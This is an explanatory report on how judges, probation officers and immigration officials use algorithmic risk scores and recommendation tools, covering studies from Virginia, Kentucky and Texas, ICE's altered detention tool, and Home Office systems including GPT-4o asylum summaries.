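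### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia brought risk scores into sentencing to keep people out of prison. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it hoped to free prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation, other alternatives or shorter terms. From July 2002, a points-based tool was used to score people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Those who scored below the cut-off were classed as low-risk, and a ticked box on the cover page recommended an alternative punishment.

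*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared people just above the cut-off with otherwise very similar people just below it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The tick affected sentencing even though judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where it appeared.

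The researchers compared sentences before and after the tool was introduced, using ineligible offenders as a comparison group to account for other changes in the courts. On average, neither the chance of jail or prison nor the length of sentences changed. But sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a warning, although the tool could only recommend leniency.

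New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point in the main analysis, even though shifting prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced reoffending. Other measures of reoffending showed no consistent change.

Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. But judges tend to consider young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac found that people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older offenders, after courts began using the tool. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. By protecting young people from the formula's full effect, judges gave up some of its ability to prevent crime. That is a defensible choice at sentencing,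 where risk is only one consideration.

Statewide, the gap between Black and white offenders' sentences did not measurably change, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in Black offenders' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the tool, Black offenders' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white offenders' sentences. Black offenders' higher scores explain part of this increase, but judges were also about three percentage points less likely to spare a Black offender jail or prison than a white offender with a similar high score and the same recommended sentence.

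Judges also appeared to use the tool less over time. One judge compared using it to going to psychics. A survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite found that only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the result.

The study is limited because court staff completed the assessment for only about 70% of the people who seemed eligible, and because many sentences came from plea deals, so the decisions attributed to judges were partly made by prosecutors. The peer-reviewed version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), still reaches much the same conclusion, with no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that strictly following the tool's recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

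### Bail reform in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in bail decisions, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. The increase faded as judges went back to their old habits.

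Kentucky had calculated risk scores since 1976, according to an account of Albright's research by the Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. In June 2011, judges also began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants. Because the scores were already in use, Albright could attribute judges' greater leniency in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

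Defendants did not benefit equally from the leniency. In earlier work on the same reform, Albright found that judges were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same moderate score. The racial gap in bail grew after the reform, but Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of that growth to geography. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient advice and judges in more mixed counties ignore it, white defendants gain more across the state without any judge treating the races differently. A defendant in a more mixed county loses out either way, but unequal treatment by individual judges calls for reviewing their decisions, while differences between counties call for examining which courts use the tool.

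A later Kentucky programme released low-level arrestees automatically, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025) estimates in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that it cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the rise in rearrests, 0.7 points, was too small to distinguish from zero. The programme covered only minor cases, so it can't show what would happen to people facing serious charges. But it suggests that Kentucky's earlier advice achieved little mainly because judges were free to decline it, rather than because the state had nobody it could safely release.

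### What systematic reviews conclude

The studies above are among the strongest, and their results are less favorable to risk tools than those of the literature as a whole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools. Places that used the tools had lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and lower reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

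An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without the tool. If 30% of people would go to jail without it, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.63 gives odds of 0.27, or about 21% of people. A reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%. The reviewers call these reductions small, though a fall in jailing from 30% to 21% would be well worth having if it were real.

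The risk tools may not have caused the drop in jail rates. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county that adopts a risk tool has often already decided to jail fewer people, and may change its bail rules or hire more pretrial staff in the same year. Anyone who simply compared jail rates before and after would then credit the tool with the whole drop. The Dane County trial, which found no effect on days in jail, avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight than its single county might suggest.

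A 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools had affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but it also reported a shortage of good studies. Given the results from Virginia's most responsive courts, this finding should not reassure a court that has never checked its own figures.

### How consistent judges are by themselves

A tool that changes little may still be useful if judges' own decisions are poor, and much evidence suggests they are erratic. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026). The magistrates chose between a personal bond, with no upfront payment, and a secured bond with a cash amount. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two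 different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of decisions, after the researchers set aside cases that no simple rule could explain. But each magistrate followed a different rule, and two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

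The 55% figure probably overstates how inconsistent the magistrates were. They refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so two cases picked at random from the full set would have the same result about 71% of the time. The matched cases must have been unusually open to disagreement. Some of the inconsistency was also justified. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of the decisions that no simple rule could explain, and every one involved an error in the data, a charge in another county or some detail of the case that the database lacked.

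Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report extreme variation among judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assign cases at random. They describe a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that their machine-learning formula could have cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing crime, or cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people.

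Those savings depend on judges following the formula's recommendations, and judges in Virginia and Kentucky mostly did not. Scores can also make decisions less consistent if one judge relies on them and another ignores them. In Dane County, however, commissioners moved closer to a common standard when they had the scores, without measurable harm. That is a modest advantage for a court worried about unequal treatment, provided the standard itself is fair.

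### Why small averages can hide large effects on people

In Dane County, the overall rate of cash bail differed by less than half a percentage point between the two groups. But the table above implies that, of the 948 people whose commissioner had the scores, about 28 got cash bail because of the scores and about 21 avoided it because of them, together roughly one person in twenty. These are estimates from a sample, and the true numbers could be higher because opposite shifts within a row of the table cancel out.

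PBS Wisconsin described a hearing for one such person, who had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one over an alleged assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, which would have kept him in jail if he couldn't find the money. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the tool.

Others have had the opposite experience. A man who spoke to The Intercept blamed a risk assessment for helping to keep him in jail, and said he felt as if he were "being convicted before even being convicted". An average close to zero doesn't reflect either man's experience.

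The averages matter to a county deciding whether to buy a tool, but an official can't use them to decide how carefully to check a score, because the person being scored might be in the 5%.

### How far this applies to probation officers

The judges' results apply only in part to probation work. In Dane County, clerks with no stake in the case calculated the score, and the researchers could randomise whether the commissioner saw it. When an officer prepares a pre-sentence report, the score may shape the interview questions, the wording of the report and the proposed sentence. A judge who never looks at the score can still be influenced by it through the officer's proposal. Researchers would have to withhold the score from the officer to measure that influence, and none of the studies above did so.

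In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in the risk worksheets before the judge saw them, and the result was available during plea negotiations. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that staff had manipulated answers for defendants near the cut-off score, which is reassuring about one agency's forms. But their study measures the combined effect of everyone who handled the score, so it can't separate the officer's effect from the judge's.

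After years of public opposition, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the risk scores. The tool now prompts judges to order more information, usually a pre-sentence report, on people it rates as low or high risk. In interviews published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges mostly said they ignored the prompt because they didn't find it helpful. When a judge does act on it, the score affects the defendant mainly through what the probation officer then writes.

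Judges in Virginia and Kentucky used the scores less over time, but probation officers may not do the same. The judges could stop reading the form, whereas probation staff in England and Wales have to calculate the scores for every court report they write.

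## Pressure on officials from employers, parties and politics

People can influence a probation officer's advice through the risk score she has to calculate. Either side in a case can sway the ratings she enters. An agency can change the threshold or recommendation attached to the score, so that the same answers lead to a different result. Managers, politicians and newspapers can make it so risky to depart from the score that few officers try.

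### Scoring for the side that pays

Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of an assessor to score a case in favour of the side that engaged them. It is hard to measure in real cases because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. If prosecution experts give higher scores than defence experts, they may have leaned towards their side after it hired them, or it may have hired them because they always score high. Field studies can't tell which, according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*

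For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offender files. They misled some into believing that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Big Think reported that all of them scored the same four files. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

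Each expert used two instruments, and the gap was wider on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which left more to judgement. On it, the assessor rates 20 traits and behaviours, such as lack of remorse, at 0, 1 or 2. If a man apologised to his victim but also complained about his sentence, one expert might honestly give him 1 for lack of remorse and another 2. An expert who settles five such doubts in the same direction moves the total by five points out of 40, even though no single rating looks wrong.

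The other instrument was STATIC-99R, the tool with ten mostly fixed items that Dutch probation officers also use. A man's age and earlier convictions are the same whoever is paying, so an expert has less room to favour the paying side. More structure therefore reduces allegiance but does not remove it, because the assessor still has to interpret the file when it is unclear about an old charge or about how well the offender knew the victim.

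Most of these experts probably didn't cheat. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how experts can develop allegiance without intending to favour a side, both by coming to feel part of a team and by giving more attention to evidence that fits the team's case. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could compare them with other people's, but the participants still thought they were unbiased, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Other surveys, reviewed in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, found that forensic evaluators see bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and believe that willpower and introspection can correct it. An officer's sincere belief that she is neutral is therefore weak evidence that her ratings are neutral.

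The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be among probation officers, whom neither side hires. Officers' ties to a side are looser but last much longer. An officer may work with the same prosecutors and police for years, or supervise the same man for eighteen months before she rates him again, while the experts in the experiment were hired only to review some files. Any such leaning will probably appear in rated items, such as attitude and cooperation, before it appears in the criminal record.

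### Ratings adjusted to reach a band

Officers also adjust ratings deliberately. Marciniak's *Algorithmic policing* (2022) summarises studies by Gwen Robinson (2003) and Kelly Hannah-Moffat and colleagues (2009) of people who supervise offenders in the UK and Canada. It reports that officers used their discretion over what they entered to get scores that matched their own judgement and to prevent what they saw as racial bias in the tool. The Virginia pretrial officer who would "play with" a defendant's answers on employment and drug history did much the same.

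Some of these officers had a respectable motive. An officer who thinks a formula overstates the risk of Black defendants, and who expects her manager to refuse an override, may see a lower rating for "attitude" as the only way to be fair. But the judge then reads a score that looks like an independent check on the officer's opinion when it actually repeats that opinion. If officers often enter whatever answers produce the result they expect, the data is also spoiled for later tests of the tool, which will partly measure how well the officers predict.

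Once officers treat ratings as adjustable, a manager can also ask for adjustments. Suppose an office has more high-risk cases than it can supervise, and the manager asks staff to "look again" at everyone just above the line. An officer changes the rating of one man's housing from a serious problem to a moderate one, although his housing has not changed. He drops to a lower risk band, since a single rating can be enough to move someone in the middle of the scale. The officers Robinson and Hannah-Moffat studied were following their own judgement, not a manager's orders, so this research is better evidence that scores can be adjusted this way than that employers ask for it.

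An officer who gets such a request can consider whether she has learned anything new about the person. If she has, she should record it and change the rating. If she only disagrees with the result, she should keep the rating and request an override, which at least creates a record.

### How the US immigration agency removed the release recommendation

An agency that controls the tool doesn't need to influence individual ratings. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport, and in many cases its officers must decide whether to detain the person until the case ends. Federal regulations allow an officer to release someone who shows that they are not a danger and are likely to attend their hearings. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a points-based tool, the Risk Classification Assessment. According to *Punishing with Impunity*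 (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the department meant the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or were dangerous.

ICE's tool rated each person's flight risk and danger as low, medium or high, then made one of four recommendations: release without bond, release on bond, detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Around 2015, ICE removed the recommendation of bond. In June 2017 it removed release as well, so the tool could only recommend detention or pass the case to a supervisor. An ICE spokesman confirmed the removal in 2018 but said that staff could override the tool, according to a news report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

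ICE seems to have changed the points at the same time. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which represented detained New Yorkers, described the new scoring in its *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020). Previously, the tool gave 14 points to people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014, none to those who had done so earlier, and one if the date was unknown. Afterwards, it appears to have given all of them 14, and 10 points were enough for "high risk". A man who had entered unlawfully in 1998 would have gone from 0 points for his entry to 14 without any change in his circumstances.

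In New York, detention without bond became almost universal. The figures below come from the political scientist David Hausman's analysis of ICE data, which Judge Hellerstein quotes in the *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

| New York Field Office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 16% | under 2% |
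| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low flight risk and low danger: released without bond | 40% | 3% |
| Low flight risk and low danger: bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Low flight risk and low danger: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

Even before the change, officers detained about half of the people whom the tool rated low on both counts. Afterwards they detained nearly all of the people with that rating, although if the scoring did become stricter in 2017, these people were presumably at least as safe as those rated low earlier.

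Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden removal of the tool's release recommendation to estimate the effect of that change. It cut releases by about half, from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Officers became only slightly less likely to follow a recommendation to detain, so they did little to make up for the missing releases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

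In New York, releases fell by far more than half, which suggests that the tool was not the only cause. The detained people alleged that the New York office had also adopted an unwritten policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied this, arguing that its officers still considered each person individually and that a supervisor, not the tool, made the final decision. It also pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges.

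Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected these explanations because ICE had not shown that the people it arrested suddenly became riskier in 2017, and the number of arrested people with no criminal record had gone up. He found it likely that the detained people would prove the policy existed, and at the end of March 2020 he ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those before 6 June 2017. This was a preliminary finding, made without a trial. But ICE only denied having a blanket policy and never argued that one would have been lawful.

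The order changed little. In November 2020, an official from the New York office testified that the office was still using the altered tool and considering its recommendations. The office had added a worksheet for officers to record their reasons, but nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. The two sides settled in 2022. From then until February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, and Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that it was violating the settlement, as Newsday reported. According to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, published by The Bronx Defenders, the other legal organisation in the case, he ordered ICE to agree a compliance plan and extended monitoring of the office.

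Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, conclude that the altered tool automatically recommended detention for hundreds of thousands of people and gave punishment "a veneer of risk". The second point matters more for impartiality. Officials can apply a stricter policy impartially, but the law in these cases still required a judgement about the individual, and the tool made a detention policy look like the result of such a judgement.

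### What an immigration officer could have seen and done

An ICE officer in New York had a good chance of noticing that the tool had changed. In June 2017, the agency emailed its field offices about the new version, explaining that it no longer recommended release and that its recommendations would now comply with President Trump's executive orders on immigration enforcement. An officer who missed the email could still have noticed that the tool had stopped recommending release, even for people it rated low on both flight risk and danger.

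The new points were probably harder to notice. Evans and Koulish describe themselves as the first outsiders to get access to the algorithm, and the detained people's lawyers obtained the scoring rules only through the lawsuit. An officer who saw the man from Queens rated "high risk" might have assumed that the rating was based on something in his record.

Officers could still order release, and the right questions under the regulations were whether the person was dangerous and whether they would come to court. The recommendation no longer helped to answer these questions, because the tool would recommend detention, or at most refer the case to someone more senior, whatever the answers were. To stay impartial, an officer would therefore have had to set the recommendation aside, look at the facts and write down a conclusion on each question.

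Supervisors overruled officers so readily that most officers who did this would not have got many people released, but their written conclusions could still matter at a later bond hearing. In New York, people waited between several weeks and nearly three months for a first hearing before an immigration judge, who may consider any information available. According to the lawsuit's original complaint, *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (The Intercept, 2020), about 40% of those who got a bond hearing were granted bond. A note from the arresting agency's own officer that a man had a steady address and no record of violence would have been useful evidence at such a hearing, if his lawyer could get it.

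The worksheets that New York officers filled in were much less useful. When lawyers asked about one that gave a single reason for detention, the ICE official replied that the officer might have considered other factors without writing them down. That may be true, but without a written record the officer can't prove it later.

Putting most of the blame on these officers would be unfair. They could have kept honest records and sometimes won an argument with a supervisor, but only the agency could restore the release recommendation.

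### Blame after a serious further offence

Pressure can also affect officials without anyone changing the score or the answers. In England and Wales, when someone on probation commits a serious violent or sexual offence, the Probation Service automatically reviews how it supervised them. These "serious further offences" involve fewer than 0.5% of the probation caseload, according to *Probation services in the spotlight*. The reviews are normally internal and unpublished. But after Damien Bendall and Jordan McSweeney committed murders while under supervision, the justice secretary asked for independent reviews, and their publication in early 2023 led to more political and media scrutiny of probation.

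An officer makes a defensive decision when she chooses the option that would be easiest to justify after a disaster, even though she thinks another is better. Suppose a man's score puts him in the high band, but his officer believes that a year of treatment has made him much safer. If she moves him down and he attacks someone, a reviewer will see from the file that she overrode a high score. Nobody will investigate if she leaves him in the high band and he attends a year of unnecessary appointments.

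A defensive officer can always raise a low score to avoid blame. This differs from automation bias, because she may not believe the score at all. Such defensiveness would also help explain why nearly all overrides in US federal probation made supervision stricter. If fewer than 5 in every 1,000 people commit a serious further offence, an officer who treats all 1,000 as dangerous is wrong about at least 995 of them.

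In the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), Kelly Grehan considers how media coverage of serious further offences can influence practice, and asks whether risk aversion and defensive decisions overshadow rehabilitation. The article is a practitioner's argument and does not measure the effect. The number of people recalled to prison reached 13,583 in March 2025, 49% more than in June 2021, but defensive decisions are only one possible reason. More breaches or a change in the rules would also raise the number.

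Marciniak's research with police shows how a score affects officers' fear of blame. In 2018 he interviewed seven officers in an English force that gives everyone in its database of suspects and offenders an automated score. A machine-learned decision tree estimates the risk of reoffending, and the software multiplies this by a harm score based on the person's offences, with 100 points for a murder and 40 for a burglary. Officers liked the scores partly because they couldn't watch everyone and were afraid of missing somebody. A decision that took the score into account was also easier to defend. One chief inspector said of a high score that rested on old offences, "fine at least we looked at it and made that decision".

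The same chief inspector worried that someone would one day find a high score in the system that nobody had acted on and ask, "Why didn't you do it?" Before the scores existed, an officer who overlooked a dangerous man could say that nobody had known, but now there is a record of the warning. In meetings about priorities, officers found they had to justify their decisions against the scores, especially when they wanted to ignore one.

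The officers still used their own judgment. One woman appeared on the most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry. They hadn't charged her, and officers took her off the list after checking the file. But Marciniak interviewed early adopters and heavy users whom a manager had introduced to him, and he doesn't claim that they represent the force. Colleagues with less confidence in the software or less experience of it might defer to it more or ignore it altogether.

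### Workload and targets

Probation officers in England and Wales have very little time to check files. The Public Accounts Committee's *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales*, published in February 2026, estimates that they have worked at an average of 118% of capacity for several years, and notes that the true figure is probably much higher. At 118%, an officer has nearly six days of work to do in every five. The vacancy rate for probation officers rose from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2025.

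Over a similar period, the committee of MPs found, the share of cases in which practitioners had adequately assessed the risk of harm fell from 60% in 2018–19 to 28% in 2024. The committee doesn't discuss risk scores, so its figures can't show whether overworked officers rely more on the scores, though that seems likely.

Targets can make this worse if they measure the wrong thing. A manager can easily count how many assessments staff finished on time, but has to read the files to find out how carefully they made them. An officer who spends an afternoon on a doubtful case is more likely to miss the deadline than one who accepts the score. In 2024–25 the service met 7 of its 27 performance targets, compared with half three years earlier. Its officers were failing on both speed and quality, which looks more like a shortage of staff than a habit of rushing to please managers.

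Ray Priestley, who has spent 25 years in probation, writes in *Probation Quarterly* that bureaucracy, managerialism and growing workloads have eroded officers' autonomy. In "Alert Reviewed. No Action", a *Probation Quarterly* article on automated alerts, Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus argue that records should include the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. A note with only the four words of their title does not show how carefully the officer considered the case.

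Staff shortages also give an employer a reason to want lower scores. The Probation Service plans to reduce supervision for lower-risk people, so each person in a low band will take up less of an officer's time. Nobody has shown that managers are moving people to lower bands to save work, but the temptation will grow if caseloads do. Fear of a serious further offence creates the opposite pressure, towards higher scores. An officer could face both in the same week, from a manager who wants fewer high-risk cases and from reporters asking why someone who committed murder wasn't rated high-risk.

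The Public Accounts Committee wants the government to set clear thresholds for how much risk it will accept. This would help officers if ministers stood by the thresholds after a serious offence. An officer who had supervised someone lightly, as the policy required, could then point out that the government had accepted the risk in advance.

### When a fixed score protects an officer

Supporters of risk scores can use much of this argument in their favour. If a score makes decisions easier to defend, it should also help an officer resist pressure. Suppose a local newspaper wants a man on weekly reporting, and a manager hints that this would be wise. If the officer has only her own opinion that monthly reporting is enough, she will find it hard to refuse. But if the man scores 12% and everyone below 20% normally reports monthly, she can reply that he is being treated like others in that range,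 and the manager has to explain why he should be an exception.

The history of the immigration tool supports this argument. Until 2017, an officer who released someone on the tool's recommendation could cite the agency's own software to defend the decision. When the tool stopped recommending release, releases halved, although the regulations still allowed officers to release the same people. Some officers had probably just followed the tool, but others may have wanted to release people and no longer had a recommendation to cite. Albright suggests a similar explanation for the greater leniency of Kentucky's bail judges.

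But an agency can easily take that protection away. ICE changed the tool for the whole country and told its staff by email. A score shields an officer from her employer only if the employer can't quietly change it. She is better protected if an outside body has to approve changes to the formula and thresholds, or at least if the agency has to publish them with reasons.

If the answers behind the score come from court records, a manager who wants a different result has little to argue about, but if half of them are the officer's ratings, he can ask her to reconsider her view of the man's attitude. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, too, the experts' loyalties had less effect on the instrument with more fixed items. But a score made only of fixed facts can't reflect how the man has changed.

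A score can protect an officer only if they agree with it. A Dutch officer who rightly doubted a prisoner's low OxRec score had to explain herself, while colleagues who followed the faulty software could cite its scores.

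## Presenting officers and the use of scores in hearings

By the time a risk score comes up in a hearing, several people may have reworded it. Suppose a probation officer assesses a man who is in prison for robbery, and the formula puts his chance of reconviction within two years at 34%. She records the percentage and the band, which is medium. A Home Office caseworker then decides to deport him and writes in the decision letter that he poses "a medium risk of reoffending". Fourteen months after the assessment, a presenting officer reads the letter in the appeal bundle (the documents that the judge and both sides work from) and tells the tribunal that the man is likely to reoffend.

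In this example, a 34% chance has become "likely", though nobody meant to mislead the judge. The judge also hasn't heard what event the formula predicts, over what period, or how old the score is. The man's lawyer may not be able to correct this unless the original assessment is in the bundle.

Scores matter more in some immigration hearings than in others. A judge deciding on immigration bail must consider how likely the person is to break bail conditions or commit an offence. In a deportation appeal, the judge weighs the risk of reoffending alongside factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the effect on the person's children. But most asylum appeals are about whether the person would be in danger abroad. A reoffending score is seldom relevant to that, and an officer who brings it up may only prejudice the judge.

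There seems to be no published research on how presenting officers use risk scores. Probation assessments appear in deportation appeals, but nobody seems to have checked how accurately presenting officers describe them. Home Office caseworkers use automated tools at earlier stages, but there is no public evidence that presenting officers use them.

### What officers must disclose and concede

The Home Office's code of conduct tells presenting officers to disclose relevant material whether or not it helps their case. The law requires less. In *Kerrouche* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary must not knowingly mislead the tribunal, including by leaving out material that the department knows, or ought to know, would undermine its case. The Upper Tribunal confirmed in *Nimo* (2020) that this is the duty in immigration appeals. It refused to make the Home Office disclose its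 interviewer's written comments about the couple in every case of a suspected marriage of convenience.

An appellant may never learn about a risk score that the caseworker saw but didn't mention. The tribunal's procedure rules require the Home Office to send the appellant any unpublished document that it relies on or that the decision letter refers to. If the letter cites a risk assessment, the appellant should therefore get it. If the assessment influenced the caseworker but the letter discusses only the offence, the rules may not cover it. An officer who follows the code would disclose it anyway if it was relevant.

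The duty not to mislead also affects how an officer describes a score. She should be able to tell the judge what event it predicts, over what period, when it was calculated, and whether anyone has tested the formula on people like the appellant. If she doesn't know, she should say so. If she knows that the agency has stopped using the tool because of a fault, as the Dutch probation organisations did with OxRec, she can't present its score as sound.

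Suppose the appellant's lawyer shows during the hearing that a high score counts a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. The presenting officer should concede that the score is wrong, even if she still thinks the appellant is dangerous. She can keep relying on other evidence, such as a recent threat, but if the decision can't be justified without the score, Home Office policy may require her to stop defending the decision. A concession helps the appellant because judges rarely reopen a fact that the Home Office has accepted.

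### IPIC and the effort of saying no

Home Office caseworkers use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out people for immigration decisions or enforcement action and recommends what to do. The campaign group Privacy International writes in *Automating the hostile environment* that it needed a year of freedom of information requests to get details of how the tool works. The training materials the group obtained mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and "returns", which include deportations. IPIC uses data on people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and location data from GPS tags.

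The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool. On that description, it recommends an action without necessarily estimating anyone's chance of reoffending or absconding, so it is not a risk score. It raises a similar problem, though, because an official has to decide whether to follow its recommendation.

Accepting a recommendation takes less work than rejecting one. Asian Lite (2024), citing the training manuals, reported that an official accepts by clicking one button and confirming that other Home Office systems are up to date. Rejecting requires ticking boxes and writing an explanation, according to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN). If each explanation takes five minutes, rejecting ten recommendations takes about 50 minutes longer than accepting them. Privacy International also found that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, so a hasty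 acceptance is harder to undo.

The Home Office declined to say whether this design favours acceptance. It said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh each on its merits, Asian Lite reported.

A review of every recommendation is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't remove the difference in effort. Probation policy in England and Wales has the same imbalance. It is impossible to say how much the design affects caseworkers' decisions without figures on how often they reject recommendations and whether they are right to do so.

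The Home Office has refused to list the decisions on which IPIC makes recommendations, because it thinks migrants could submit false information to get a better result. Privacy International replies that nobody could cheat the tool just by knowing what kinds of recommendations it makes. That seems right, although publishing the exact rules might help some people to cheat. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, let the department keep part of the material secret under an exemption that protects immigration controls. In August 2025 Privacy International complained formally to the ICO about the Home Office's tools, and it has published many of the redacted manuals in *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). Judging by their titles, the manuals are for caseworkers, managers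 and enforcement teams, not presenting officers.

IPIC could still affect a hearing. Suppose a man on immigration bail asks a judge to remove his GPS tag. The file says that a caseworker "reviewed" the tag last month and decided to keep it, and the presenting officer repeats this to the judge. If the caseworker only clicked to accept IPIC's recommendation, the judge will give the review more weight than it deserves. The presenting officer could check by asking the caseworker for the reasons before the hearing, but the man's lawyer may not know that a tool was used. Schwarzmann (2024), a lawyer for migrants, writes in *The Computer Says So* that the Home Office has never notified any of her clients about the use of such a tool.

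The records behind a recommendation can also be wrong. Privacy International points to thousands of cases where entries had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Helios, a separate system for border checks, also held incorrect records. The Home Office launched it in October 2024 without a proper way for staff to report errors, and staff wrongly detained people for extra checks, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. By March 2026 the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Presenting officers should therefore check any Home Office record they rely on against the original document where they can.

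### The visa tool that used nationality

Until 2020, the Home Office used a streaming tool that rated the risk of visa applications red, amber or green, based on nationality and other factors. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged it with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. EIN reported that the charity planned to compare the tool with checks by British immigration officers at Prague Airport. In 2004 the House of Lords held that those officers had discriminated against Roma travellers on racial grounds.

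The Home Office responded that it had always used processes to allocate cases efficiently, but allocation can affect the result. Suppose two applicants each have an unexplained bank deposit. The official handling the red application spends an hour on it and refuses it because of the deposit, while the official handling the green one doesn't notice the deposit. Both decisions look reasonable on paper, and if refusals are more common among red applications, the ratings will seem accurate.

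Such a rating is hard to contest in an appeal because the refusal letter would discuss the deposit and would not have to mention the colour. The presenting officer might sincerely defend the refusal without knowing that the applicant's nationality had led to the closer check. The Home Office agreed to withdraw the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### AI summaries in asylum cases

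Asylum caseworkers now use two tools built on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions from the department's reports on conditions in other countries. Neither tool makes predictions. The search tool came into full use in July 2025 and the summaries followed in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*.

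A summary needs a different check from a risk score. Nobody can tell from one man's file whether his score of 34% was correct, so checking the score means testing the formula on many people. Anyone with the transcript can check a summary against what was said. However, a language model is less consistent than the formula, which uses the same weights every time. The model can summarise one interview well and leave out the most important answer in the next.

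The Home Office piloted both tools between May and December 2024. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* reports that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the policy search saved 37 minutes. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate, and 5% of the people who used the policy search were not confident in its accuracy. The 5% describes users' opinions, not how many answers were wrong.

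Even the 9% is hard to interpret, because the department has not explained what it counted as inaccurate. A summary with a misspelt town might count the same as one missing an account of torture. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. These references would have made errors much easier to find, but the designers left them out to keep the pilot simple.

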